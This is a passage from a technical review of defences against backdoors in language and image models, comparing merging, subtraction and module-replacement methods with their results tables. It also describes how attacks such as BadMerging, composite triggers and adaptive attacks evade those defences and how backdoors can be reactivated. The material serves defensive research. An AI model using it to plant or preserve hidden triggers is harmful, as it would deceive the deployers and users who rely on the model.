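### Guided Module Substitution

MSD splits a model about evenly without testing where the backdoor is. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's behaviour to decide which parts to replace. The defender is a developer who trained a model on untrustworthy data and discovered a backdoor after deployment. The developer still has the training data, or about 1% of it, and one other model for a similar task, which the paper calls a proxy.

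GMS first draws two small samples from the training data. It uses a random sample as a proxy for clean data, assuming that most examples are clean. As a proxy for poisoned data, it uses the examples on which the suspect model is most confident, because backdoored models often predict with unusually high confidence when a trigger is present.

For any mixture of the two models, GMS then calculates a score:

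score = (1 − α) × fall in ASR + α × (1 − fall in accuracy)

Both falls are relative to the suspect model, and α is normally 0.4. A lower α puts more weight on removing the backdoor.

The search begins by replacing every module with the proxy's version. In each round, it tests restoring the original modules, either one type across all the selected layers or one whole layer, and makes the change with the highest score. It stops after five rounds without improvement and returns the best mixture found. For RoBERTa-large, this takes four minutes on one GPU.

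Suppose replacing every layer lowers the ASR by 95 points and accuracy by 7. The score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.942. If restoring one original layer recovers 4 points of accuracy and raises the ASR by 1 point, the score rises to 0.952, so restoring it is worthwhile. If the ASR rises by 5 points instead, the score falls to 0.928, which suggests that the layer carries part of the backdoor.

### Is the result better than the proxy?

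GMS starts from the proxy, so the proxy is the natural baseline. The table averages results over four backdoors in RoBERTa-large (rare words, an inserted sentence, synonyms and sentence structure).

| | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean accuracy** | | | | |
| Backdoored model | 95.9 | 89.5 | 95.0 | 85.1 |
| Proxy | 89.1 | 84.1 | 70.2 | 84.4 |
| GMS | 91.8 | 86.4 | 91.4 | 84.6 |
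| **ASR** | | | | |
| Averaging with the proxy | 64.9 | 72.4 | 89.9 | 58.0 |
| Proxy | 9.1 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 50.1 |
| GMS | 6.6 | 16.8 | 3.7 | 44.1 |
| Clean-model baseline | 8.9 | 22.1 | 1.0 | 39.8 |

GMS removes nearly all of each backdoor, while averaging with the same proxy leaves most of it. For the synonym backdoor, the attack success rate on SST-2 was 9.7% after GMS and 58.8% after averaging. On AG News, it was 3.2% after GMS and 78.0% after averaging.

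However, the clean proxy already has a low ASR by itself, so the benefit of GMS is the accuracy it adds. On SST-2 and MNLI, it adds between two and three points, less than half of the gap between the proxy and the backdoored model. On OLID it adds almost nothing. GMS helps most on AG News, where the proxy was trained on BBC news articles and was only 70% accurate. GMS raised the accuracy to 91% with little increase in the ASR. GMS is therefore most useful when the available proxy is poor at the task.

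Tong and colleagues also tested GMS on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA to classify film reviews. All twelve ASRs were at most five points above the clean-model baseline. For the synonym backdoor, the ASR was 12.2% in Llama, 3.8% in Mistral and 16.4% in Qwen. Accuracy fell by roughly three to five points on average. Neither these tests nor those of MSD cover models that write free text.

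### What GMS needs from the data

A rough division of the data is enough, but the poisoned examples matter. When Tong and colleagues gave GMS only clean data, the ASR was still low, at 4.7%, but accuracy was 88.3%, no better than the proxy's. Without poisoned examples, the search can't identify which of the suspect model's modules are safe to put back.

The scoring formula shows how much contamination GMS can tolerate. Let p be the poisoned share of the "clean" sample and q the clean share of the "poisoned" sample. The score favours accuracy and opposes the backdoor only if

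α(1 − p) > (1 − α)q and (1 − α)(1 − q) > αp

With α = 0.4 and a perfect poisoned sample (q = 0), both conditions hold as long as the clean sample contains any clean examples. If half of the poisoned sample is actually clean, p, the poisoned share of the clean sample, must stay below 25%. In tests on AG News, GMS worked when 70% of the clean sample was poisoned but failed completely at 80%, with an ASR of 99.75%. On SST-2, it still worked at 90%.

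Somebody who has downloaded a model usually has none of this data, but might reuse a pattern of replacements from another attack. On SST-2, Tong and colleagues applied the pattern that GMS had found for the rare-word backdoor to models with the other three backdoors. The ASRs were between 9.8% and 22.3%, somewhat higher than with a separate search for each attack but far below those for averaging.

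### Backdoored proxies and backdoors that return

The proxy doesn't have to be clean, according to Tong and colleagues. A proxy with a sentence-structure backdoor lowered the ASR of the suspect model's rare-word backdoor from 100% to 4.5%, and a proxy with different rare words lowered it to about 7%. When both models had the same trigger words, the ASR stayed at 100%.

These figures cover only the suspect model's backdoor. The paper doesn't report whether the repaired model has acquired the proxy's backdoor, which is a serious risk because the search starts with every module taken from the proxy. The score wouldn't detect that backdoor either, since the suspect model's training data contains no examples of the proxy's trigger. The MSD experiments are more informative here because they measure the backdoors of both source models.

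A low ASR after a repair can also be misleading because the backdoor may not be fully removed. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows that traces of it may remain in the repaired model and that an attacker can use them to reactivate it. To test how easily the backdoor comes back, the paper proposes a retuning attack, which fine-tunes the repaired model on a few poisoned examples.

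Tong and colleagues ran this test on SST-2, retuning each model on 0.1% of the original poisoned training set. The ASR rose from 3.8% to 11.9% for GMS and from 4.1% to 9.5% for a model that had never had a backdoor. The GMS model relearned the backdoor only slightly more easily than the clean one, which is good evidence that little of it was left. The averaged model's ASR rose from 84.4% to 98.2%, but averaging had barely weakened the backdoor before retuning. An average of six models would be a fairer comparison, but nobody seems to have run this test on one, or on an MSD model.

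Neither MSD nor GMS has been tested against an attack built for merging, such as BadMerging. An inherent trigger would be particularly hard to defend against, because every module the defender can swap in contains the same base weights.

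## Can a backdoor be subtracted from a merged model?

A defender can subtract a backdoor from a merged model almost completely, but only with a good estimate of what to subtract. When the defender has the attacker's trigger, one method lowers BadMerging's attack success rate (ASR) in a merged model from 99.92% to 0.05%. Defenders rarely have the trigger, and subtracting a generic backdoor removes only part of the attack. Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM) gets the best results without the trigger, by training a model to resist an estimated trigger and mixing that model into the merge.

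### Negative task vectors

If adding a task vector gives a model a behaviour, subtracting it should weaken that behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues tested this idea, which they call negation, on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the vector's direction matters.

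Dilution and masking can at most return a parameter to its base-model value, which isn't enough against an inherent trigger, because that trigger works on the base model too. Subtraction can push the parameter past that value. Suppose the trigger adds 5 points to the target class through the base model alone, and the true class leads by 4 without the trigger. Removing the attacker's whole contribution leaves the attack working, but also subtracting a vector that lowers the trigger's effect from 5 points to 3 defeats it.

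The defender can't calculate the attacker's backdoor vector, the obvious one to subtract, because the attacker publishes only the backdoored model. The vector is the difference between that model and a clean model for the same task. Training the clean model would require the attacker's task data, and a defender who had the clean model could merge it instead of the backdoored one.

### Estimating the vector from the suspect model

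*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* gets around this with a method called TBAR. The defender collects a small set of triggered images, labels them with the attacker's target class and fine-tunes the suspect model on them. The fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor, so the change in the weights is an estimate of the backdoor's direction. The defender multiplies this change by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the suspect model's weights.

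TBAR worked well on merged CLIP models attacked with BadMerging. In a TIES merge, it lowered the attack success rate to 0.05%, while accuracy fell from 74.96% to 74.54%. In a task-arithmetic merge, the attack success rate afterwards was 0.14%, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. These tests seem to have used the attacker's real trigger, which a defender would have only after discovering an attack.

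A defender without the trigger can try to reconstruct it. The team used DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes a model produce nearly the same features for every image. With these reconstructed triggers, TBAR lowered the ASR of three ordinary attacks on single CLIP models to below 1%, while accuracy fell by between one and six points. On a larger CLIP model, the ASR for BadNets was still 15.3%. DECREE doesn't detect BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger pattern. BadMerging also optimises its trigger, so DECREE may well fail against it too, but the team didn't test this.

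### Subtracting a backdoor of the defender's own

Injection Backdoor Vector Subtraction (IBVS), from Pawlak and colleagues, doesn't try to find the attacker's trigger at all. The defender takes four steps:

1. Choose any image dataset and fine-tune the base model on it.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the same dataset again, this time with a backdoor whose trigger is a plain white square.
3. Subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's weights to get a backdoor vector.
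4. Multiply this vector by a chosen strength and subtract it from the merged model.

Subtracting a defender's backdoor vector can remove an attacker's backdoor only if different backdoors change the weights in similar directions. Even when the directions are fairly similar, the subtraction is imprecise. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the defender must subtract a vector 1.67 times as long as the attacker's to cancel it. This also moves the model 1.33 times the length of the attacker's vector in an unrelated direction, which may damage its skills.

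Pawlak and colleagues measured these average similarities:

| Vectors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| BadMerging with BadNets | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The third row matters most for IBVS, which uses a simple BadNets-style backdoor against BadMerging. Its similarity of about 0.5 looks encouraging but can arise without any common backdoor. Three models that are equally far from each other form an equilateral triangle, and two sides that start at the same corner meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. Two backdoor vectors will therefore be this similar if they have one model in common, even when the rest is random variation between training runs. Pawlak and colleagues build their sparse backdoor vectors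 by subtracting several clean models from one backdoored model, so those vectors do have a model in common. They don't specify whether the vectors in the table do too. If those do, only the excess over 0.5 is evidence of a common direction.

Their other evidence is more direct. Adding one BadMerging vector to another raised the ASR, strongly when the two triggers differed only in their random seed or position in the image. The effect was weaker when the target classes or tasks differed, and a defender usually knows neither. Adding a BadNets vector also strengthened BadMerging, but not the reverse.

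The TBAR experiments had a similar result for a fixed trigger. A vector estimated from an ImageNet model also removed the backdoor from models for two other datasets, one with a different target class, leaving an ASR of about 5% or less. But both models in each pair had the same kind of trigger, whereas IBVS has to work across different kinds.

### How much does a generic vector remove?

The main tests merged one malicious model with nine clean ones for the same task. The table gives the ASR in percent at a subtraction strength of 0.3. The second trigger is a pattern from BadNets.

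| Trigger of the subtracted backdoor | CIFAR100, BadMerging | CIFAR100, sparse backdoor vector | ImageNet100, BadMerging | ImageNet100, sparse backdoor vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 27.29 | 97.21 | 84.01 | 99.99 |
| White square | 20.65 | 94.69 | 66.83 | 99.83 |
| BadNets pattern | 16.56 | 89.21 | 65.26 | 99.89 |

IBVS weakens BadMerging while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. But BadMerging still succeeds on two thirds of triggered images, and IBVS hardly affects sparse backdoor vectors, the stronger attack from the same paper.

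A stronger subtraction, at 0.5, lowered BadMerging's ASR to 11.1% on CIFAR100 and 50.7% on ImageNet100. Accuracy was still only about 0.7 points lower than without the defence, which suggests that an even stronger subtraction was feasible. The results for the strongest sparse backdoor vector at this setting are unusable because they exactly repeat the figures for a weaker version, evidently by mistake. On the larger CLIP encoder, the same subtraction lowered that attack's ASR from 94.1% to 56.8% on ImageNet100 and from 32.2% to 1.1% on CIFAR100. On ConvNeXt, the ASR after subtraction was still 73.0% and 97.0% respectively.

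The defender needs no information about the attacker's data, target class or trigger to use IBVS, which Pawlak and colleagues call "assumption-free". But the method does assume that the unknown backdoor resembles the defender's own, and the modest results suggest that this is only partly true. Pawlak and colleagues also don't report a random-vector control like the one in the GPT-2 experiment, so some of the improvement could come from disturbing the weights in any direction. The defender can't measure the ASR, so they can only use the loss of accuracy to decide how much to subtract. An appendix describes the method more modestly as a simple baseline.

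All of these defence tests merged models for the same task, where BadMerging is weakest. Zhu and colleagues also tried IBVS, at a strength of 2.0, on merges of models for six different tasks. The ASR fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy fell by 21 points. On the larger CLIP encoder, the ASR rose from 85.0% to 90.3%. IBVS took 3.7 hours, mostly to train two new models, although a defender could reuse the vector for other merges of the same base.

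### Training a model against the backdoor

LFPM, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the generic vector with one trained for the particular merge. The defender trains an anti-backdoor model and mixes it with the backdoored merge:

purified weights = (1 − α) × merged weights + α × anti-backdoor weights

Every term in this formula is added, despite the name. The anti-backdoor model is supposed to have learned the opposite response to the trigger, so that adding it cancels the backdoor.

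For this to work, the defender has to account for the mixing while training the anti-backdoor model. Building a new set of mixed weights at every training step would be cumbersome, so LFPM relies on cross-task linearity, described earlier, which means that mixing two models' weights gives approximately the same features as mixing their features. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reported an early form of this, but only for models trained on the same task and only for the direction of the features. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended it to different tasks in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. They fine-tuned image networks on digits rotated by different angles and on different groups of CIFAR-100 classes. In the last three layers, the features of the mixed-weight model closely matched the mixed features in both direction and length.

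LFPM uses 10,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet and no data from the merged tasks. The training has three steps:

1. **Split the features.** CLIP describes each image with 512 features. LFPM looks for 16 directions in this space that carry little information about what the image shows. A classifier should do well without them and badly with nothing else.
2. **Learn a substitute for the trigger.** The substitute is a visual prompt, a short list of learned numbers that the model processes along with the image. LFPM adjusts the prompt until it moves the merged model's features strongly along the 16 directions, and in much the same way for every image. The prompt must also leave the base model's other features nearly unchanged.
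3. **Train the anti-backdoor model.** LFPM repeatedly changes the prompt a little to cause more errors, then updates the anti-backdoor model to correct them.

Leaving out some details, the third step looks for the anti-backdoor weights that minimise

L(clean images) + max over small prompt changes of L((1 − α) × merged features + α × anti-backdoor features)

where L is the classification error measured against the correct labels. Unlike DAM's objective, this one therefore penalises confident wrong answers. LFPM averages the second term over values of α from 0.9 to 1.0. It also adds a tenth of the merged model's gradient to each update, to keep the training aimed at the backdoor that is actually in the merge.

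Zhu and colleagues justify the first step with a lemma. If a disturbance leaves a linear classifier's output unchanged, it must be at right angles to the directions the classifier uses to recognise its classes. The lemma is correct, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CLIP only 512 features, so the class directions probably span the whole space, in which case no disturbance can be at right angles to all of them. The 16 directions would then be only the ones that matter least for classification.

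### Results against BadMerging and LoBAM

In the main experiment, the attacker contributed a CIFAR100 model to a six-task merge and targeted one class of car. The table gives average clean accuracy over the six tasks and the ASR on cars, both in percent. SAU is the adversarial repair method discussed earlier. SAM and PAM fine-tune a model so that small changes to its weights don't cause errors, and here they used the prompts LFPM had learned. The last two columns give results for an attacker who prepared for LFPM.

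| Defence | BadMerging: accuracy | ASR | LoBAM: accuracy | ASR | Adaptive attack: accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 98.4 | 58.4 | 86.1 | 62.7 | 99.96 |
| IBVS | 42.9 | 64.2 | 38.8 | 8.6 | 44.0 | 80.1 |
| SAU | 47.0 | 63.0 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 54.9 | 99.2 |
| SAM | 40.6 | 10.0 | 53.7 | 3.2 | 41.1 | 32.3 |
| PAM | 46.7 | 4.4 | 52.2 | 3.1 | 49.1 | 18.1 |
| LFPM | 58.7 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 3.8 | 57.1 | 2.4 |

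An ASR of 0.5% is about chance level for 196 classes of car. The clean cars model on its own put 79.3% of triggered images in the attacker's class, so LFPM both undid the attacker's contribution and repaired a weakness that the clean model also had, as a defence against inherent triggers needs to do.

LFPM lowered average accuracy by five points, nearly all of it on two tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but by less than three points on each of the other tasks. ImageNet contains mostly photographs of everyday objects, so training on it may preserve the skills it exercises and weaken the others. If so, a defender with some images from each task could probably do better.

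The ASR also stayed low in other merges. With two independent attackers, the average ASR on the two target tasks fell from 91.9% to 5.3%. On CIFAR-10, one of those targets, it fell to 9.8%, close to a clean model's 10.6%. LFPM also lowered the ASR to about 1% with plain averaging, TIES and a related merging algorithm, and with the larger CLIP encoder. It took 19 minutes, compared with hours for IBVS.

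Against LoBAM, LFPM has little advantage over SAM, which had a slightly lower ASR and less than one point lower accuracy. The defender used α = 0.8 in that test, so the original merge contributed only a fifth of the final weights. This dilution may account for part of LFPM's effect. Mixing in a model trained on the same photographs without the anti-backdoor objective would show how much, but Zhu and colleagues don't report this control. They also don't report how LFPM affects a merge that has no backdoor, which matters to a defender who can't tell whether a merge has one.

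### An attacker who prepares for LFPM

The adaptive attacker in the table changed BadMerging in two ways. The attacker made the features of triggered images resemble those of real images from the target class, so that the two would be harder for LFPM to separate. The attacker also trained the backdoor to work on random mixtures of triggered and clean features, because LFPM trains its own model on mixtures. These changes weakened every defence, but the ASR against LFPM rose only to 2.4%.

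This is a better test than most defences in this field have had, but the attacker targeted only the general ideas behind LFPM and never ran the method itself. LFPM takes 19 minutes to run and its training images are public, so an attacker could run it on a trial merge, see which triggers survive, and improve those. The attacker wouldn't know the other models in the merge, but BadMerging largely succeeded without that knowledge.

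### Is it cheaper to edit features than weights?

Zhu and colleagues say IBVS loses accuracy because it edits weights directly. The same parameters may serve both the backdoor and the model's ordinary skills, so subtracting the backdoor can damage those skills. They argue that a defender who works with the model's features instead can separate those the classifier needs from those it doesn't, and train against the backdoor while preserving the useful ones.

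They tested LFPM with some of its components removed, again against BadMerging:

| Version of LFPM | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58.7 | 1.1 |
| Without splitting the features | 55.2 | 3.9 |
| Without worst-case changes to the prompt | 57.3 | 1.4 |
| Without averaging over α and the merged model's gradient | 61.6 | 39.9 |

Splitting the features preserves 3.5 points of accuracy, which supports part of the argument. The components missing in the last row provide most of the protection and lower accuracy by about three points. Testing the central claim would require training against the same substitute trigger once through features and once through weights, which none of these versions does. SAM and PAM come closest, since they use LFPM's prompts but perturb weights. They were 12 to 18 points less accurate than LFPM against BadMerging, but only one or two points less against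 LoBAM, where every defence trained with LoRA. Limiting how much the weights can change may therefore preserve about as much accuracy as working with features.

The theory behind LFPM also doesn't cover its main result, the defence against BadMerging. That defence used α = 0.5, but after training, the features of the two models mixed linearly only for α between about 0.6 and 1.0, because the anti-backdoor model had moved far from the merged model.

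TBAR is the clearest evidence against the claim, since it edits weights directly but lowered accuracy by only about half a point on merges attacked with BadMerging. TBAR subtracted a vector estimated from the backdoor it was removing, while IBVS subtracted one from a different backdoor. That difference probably explains why IBVS lowered accuracy more.

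## What does a trusted clean model add?

Merging two models works far better when the defender trusts one of them to be clean, at least against attackers who haven't prepared for merging. *Lethe*, a defence for language models, merges the suspect model with a clean one that takes about half an hour to train. In 50 tests on text classifiers, it never left the attack success rate (ASR) above 9%. But a defender who has such a clean model could use it alone, so merging is worthwhile only when the suspect model is clearly better at the task. This mostly happens when clean data is scarce.

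### Resetting weights to the base model

The cheapest trusted model is the base model, which anyone can download from its developer. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used it to repair backdoored BERT classifiers two years before Arora and colleagues averaged fine-tuned ones. Their defender also has a few clean labelled examples, usually 64, and takes three steps:

1. Pick a random share of the suspect model's weights to keep. This share is the reserve ratio, ρ. Reset all other weights to their base-model values.
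2. Fine-tune the mixed model on the clean examples.
3. Measure clean accuracy, and raise ρ until accuracy passes a chosen threshold.

The reset deletes a random part of the suspect model's task vector and leaves the rest at full size, like DARE without the rescaling. Keeping a larger fraction ρ preserves more of the model's skill but also more of the backdoor. For a rare-word backdoor on SST-2, values of ρ between 0.05 and 0.3 worked and the best was about 0.2, which discards roughly four fifths of the task vector. The reset removes the backdoor but greatly lowers accuracy, and the fine-tuning that follows restores most of the lost accuracy.

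The table averages results over seven backdoors with word or sentence triggers, in percent.

| | SST-2 | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean accuracy** | | | |
| Backdoored model | 91.7 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the 64 examples | 76.1 | 69.5 | 82.6 |
| Fine-mixing | 89.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| **ASR** | | | |
| Backdoored model fine-tuned on the 64 examples | 100 | 100 | 100 |
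| Fine-mixing | 16.6 | 17.9 | 12.0 |

In these tests, Fine-mixing worked better than fine-tuning either model alone. Fine-tuning the suspect model had no effect on the backdoors, and fine-tuning the base model on the same 64 examples gave a classifier 11 to 22 points less accurate than Fine-mixing did.

Some of each backdoor probably remains, since Arora and colleagues measured clean-model baselines below 9% for such triggers on SST-2. The IMDB average also does not show that one rare-word backdoor still worked 66.2% of the time.

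Fine-mixing did worse on QNLI and QQP, two tasks that compare a pair of sentences. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The next table gives results for the hardest backdoor, which uses a sentence as its trigger, with different numbers of clean examples.

| Clean examples | QQP: accuracy, base model fine-tuned | QQP: accuracy, Fine-mixing | QQP: ASR | QNLI: accuracy, base model fine-tuned | QNLI: accuracy, Fine-mixing | QNLI: ASR |
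|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65.0 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 50.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| 128 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 46.3 | 67.3 | 82.5 | 77.2 |
| 256 | 73.4 | 81.1 | 41.1 | 70.1 | 81.9 | 60.7 |
| 512 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 37.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 21.9 |

With 64 examples, no reserve ratio produced a QNLI model that was both accurate and free of the backdoor. With 512, the backdoor was much weaker, but the base model fine-tuned on the same examples was by then nearly as accurate and had no backdoor. On QQP, a defender who chose Fine-mixing over the fine-tuned base model would gain three points of accuracy but accept an ASR of 38%.

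A random reset can also miss a backdoor in a single word's embedding, and clean examples that don't contain the word can't correct it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a check called embedding purification. A trigger word is rare in ordinary text but common in poisoned training data, so its embedding moves further during training than is normal for such a rare word. To score each word, the check divides the distance its embedding moved by the logarithm of the word's frequency. It then resets the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words. In one SST-2 model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored less than 0.1. Against an attack that changes only the trigger's embedding, the check lowered the ASR after Fine-mixing from 44.6% to 14.3%.

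An attacker can try to evade the check by penalising large values in the trigger's embedding during training. This raised the ASR after Fine-mixing to 21.9% on SST-2 and 32.5% on QNLI. When the defender kept the weights that had changed most, rather than a random selection, the same attack succeeded about 60% of the time on both datasets. Random selection seems to help the defence, probably because an attacker can't predict which weights will survive.

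### A clean partner for language models

*Lethe* is the closest successor to Fine-mixing for large language models. It replaces the base model with a clean model already fine-tuned for the task, so the merged model needs no further training. The two methods have not been compared directly, since Fine-mixing isn't among the eight defences in the *Lethe* experiments.

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a base model and gets back a model with a backdoor. The customer still has the training data but little computing power. The customer fine-tunes the base model with LoRA on about 10% of the data and merges the result with the suspect model. The method grew out of Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*. The two papers share most of their authors and many of their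 figures, so they don't count as independent evidence.

*Lethe* also adds definitions to the prompt. An algorithm called TextRank picks out the keywords of each input, and the defender adds their definitions from WordNet, a public dictionary database. For a question about stealing cars, the prompt would include definitions of "car" and "steal". This neutral, relevant text is meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

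The classification tests use five attacks. Three of them, BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT, edit weights directly, and a fourth, LWP, poisons the early layers. The fifth, the composite backdoor attack (CBA), plants a backdoor that works only if both "instantly" appears in the instruction and "frankly" appears in the text to classify. The table gives the mean ASR over the five attacks on SST-2, in percent.

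| Model | No defence | Definitions only | Merge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 90.9 | 83.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.8 | 89.2 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 91.3 | 85.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Merging provides nearly all of the protection. The definitions help a little, but they are a weak defence alone. In the final version of their paper (USENIX Security 2026), Chen and colleagues examined 20 cases in which the definitions failed. Seven had uninformative keywords and five had wrong definitions, including one where the defender's prompt explained "get" as a sports term. In the other eight, the definitions were fine but the backdoor still worked.

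The team tested three attacks on chat models. DTBA spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation and makes the model answer harmful questions. AutoPoison and VPI poison the instruction data, and VPI uses a topic rather than a word as its trigger. The table shows the ASR before and after the full defence.

| Model | DTBA | AutoPoison | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 65.0 → 9.5 | 35.0 → 3.0 | 28.0 → 0 |
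| Llama 2 7B | 38.0 → 8.0 | 31.5 → 0 | 43.0 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 75.0 → 16.0 | 5.0 → 0 | 55.0 → 4.0 |

The share of ordinary answers that GPT-4o judged to be good changed little in most cases. The exceptions were both in DeepSeek-R1, where the share fell from 93% to 79% with AutoPoison and rose from 74% to 85% with DTBA. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, since there were only 100 test conversations.

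*Lethe* also reduced the ASR of a backdoor that inserts an unwanted line into program code, from 29% to 4% in Llama 2 and from 43% to zero in the original Llama. The number of programming problems the models solved barely changed.

Merging worked about as well with a fully fine-tuned clean partner as with one trained with LoRA. It also cut the ASR of CBA on Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, from 100% to 5.2% in Llama 2 13B and to 1.7% in Llama 3 8B. Models without a backdoor kept their accuracy after merging, which matters to a customer who can't tell whether a model has one.

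The clean partner's training data can be synthetic. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 five examples and had it write 1,600 more. With this data, the attack success rate in Llama 2 was 6.7% and accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 3.1% and 92.9% with real data.

### Does the merging operator matter?

*Lethe* normally merges by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If t is the clean model's share and φ the angle between the two sets of weights, then

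merged weights = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] × suspect weights + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] × clean weights

When φ is small, the two fractions are practically 1 − t and t, so SLERP becomes an ordinary weighted average. Two models fine-tuned from one base normally have a small angle between them, because the base weights make up most of each. Even at 10 degrees, an equal mix multiplies each model's weights by 0.502 instead of 0.5. SLERP should therefore have little advantage over plain averaging here.

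The team compared four operators using a score that combines clean accuracy with the share of attacks that fail. Linear averaging and SLERP both scored 91.4. Passthrough, which stacks whole layers from the two models, scored 91.0, and TIES scored 87.4. In its worst case, TIES left an attack success rate of 22.5% and an accuracy of 52.6%.

This ranking is uncertain, though. *Lethe* labels all the results as Llama 2, but most of the figures for linear averaging, TIES and passthrough match those that the 2024 paper reports for the original Llama. Most of the SLERP figures come from the Llama 2 tests, so the ranking may reflect differences between the models as much as between the operators. The poor result for TIES at least agrees with the results of the two-model merges in earlier sections.

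### An attacker who expects the clean partner

Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who also trains a clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored one before delivery, to cancel what the customer's clean model will add. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of CBA on the Emotion dataset, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary attack, after *Lethe* | Adaptive attack, before *Lethe* | Adaptive attack, after *Lethe* |
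|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 3.6 | 96.4 | 13.1 |
| GPT-J | 8.9 | 87.1 | 9.9 |
| Llama | 4.8 | 70.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 100 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 100 | 10.6 |

This attack weakens the defence but doesn't defeat it, and a little algebra suggests why. If the backdoored model's task vector is b and the clean model's is c, the attacker delivers b − c, and the customer averages it with c to get b/2. The clean model's contribution cancels out, but the backdoor's is still halved. In a second test, the attacker hid the trigger in the dictionary definitions, which raised the ASR in Llama 2 to 13.5%.

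An attacker who knew that merging dilutes backdoors would amplify the backdoor, as LoBAM does. The company in this scenario is also unusually well placed to prepare, because it has the customer's base model and training data. It could train a close copy of the clean partner, test the merge, and adjust the backdoor until it survived. The *Lethe* experiments include no such attack, and merging with clean models didn't stop the merge-activated backdoor described earlier.

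### When an ordinary merge keeps both abilities

The 2024 paper calls its clean model a "conflict model" because its knowledge is supposed to contradict the backdoor. The name is a little misleading, since the model is trained only on clean data, which contains no triggers. *Lethe* uses the same kind of model.

Chen and colleagues wondered why merging should remove the backdoor at all, when people normally merge models to keep the abilities of both. They compared their defence with an ordinary merge on the Emotion dataset:

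| Merge | First model | Second model | ASR after merging | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Trained on all the clean data and 10% of the backdoor data (ASR 72%, accuracy 93%) | Trained on 10% of the clean data (ASR 6%, accuracy 93%) | 8% | 92% |
| Ordinary merge | Trained on all the clean data (ASR 1%, accuracy 93%) | Trained on backdoor data | 83% | 92% |

So merging a clean model with a backdoored one can preserve the backdoor almost completely. The toy example from the section on dilution can explain the apparent contradiction with the averaging results. Suppose the true class leads by 4 points in any model that has learned the task, and the trigger adds 7 points in the backdoored model. In both experiments, an equal merge leaves 3.5 of the trigger's 7 points.

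In the defence, both models have learned the task, so the true class still leads by 4 and the attack fails. In the ordinary merge, only the clean model has learned it, so the lead falls to 2 and the attack succeeds. The second model in the ordinary merge probably also had a stronger backdoor, since it trained on nothing else, and this would widen the gap.

The same account fits a reversed experiment, which merged a model that had learned both the backdoor and the task with one that had learned only the backdoor. The merged model kept the backdoor, which both models had learned, but lost the task, which only one had learned. Its attack success rate was 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero.

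Averaging therefore works as a defence when the merged models share a task but not a backdoor, as in the experiments of Arora and colleagues.

### Making the partner from the suspect model

A defender with no data can't train a clean model to merge with the suspect one. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes one from a copy of the suspect model instead. Its method for image classifiers, Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), first removes the backdoor from the copy, then merges the copy with the original to recover the accuracy lost in the removal.

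In the first stage, the defender looks for the neurons that carry the backdoor. The defender feeds the model images of random noise with random labels and trains it to get them wrong, typically for 20 steps. The neurons whose weights change most tend to be the same ones that change most when a model unlearns actual poisoned images. The defender deletes these neurons from the copy.

The second stage merges the copy with the original. A plain average works badly because each deleted neuron is now zero, so averaging it with its backdoored counterpart only halves the counterpart's weights. OTBR first fills the gaps using optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one arrangement to another while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Here the material is the weights of the remaining neurons, and the distance is measured between two neurons' weights. OTBR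 sends more of this material to the positions that looked most suspicious in the first stage, so that the backdoored weights there are combined with clean ones when it takes a weighted average of the two models.

The table shows averages for four attacks on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned copy alone | 62.2 | 1.8 |
| Plain merge with the original | 91.0 | 49.7 |
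| OTBR | 88.8 | 5.5 |

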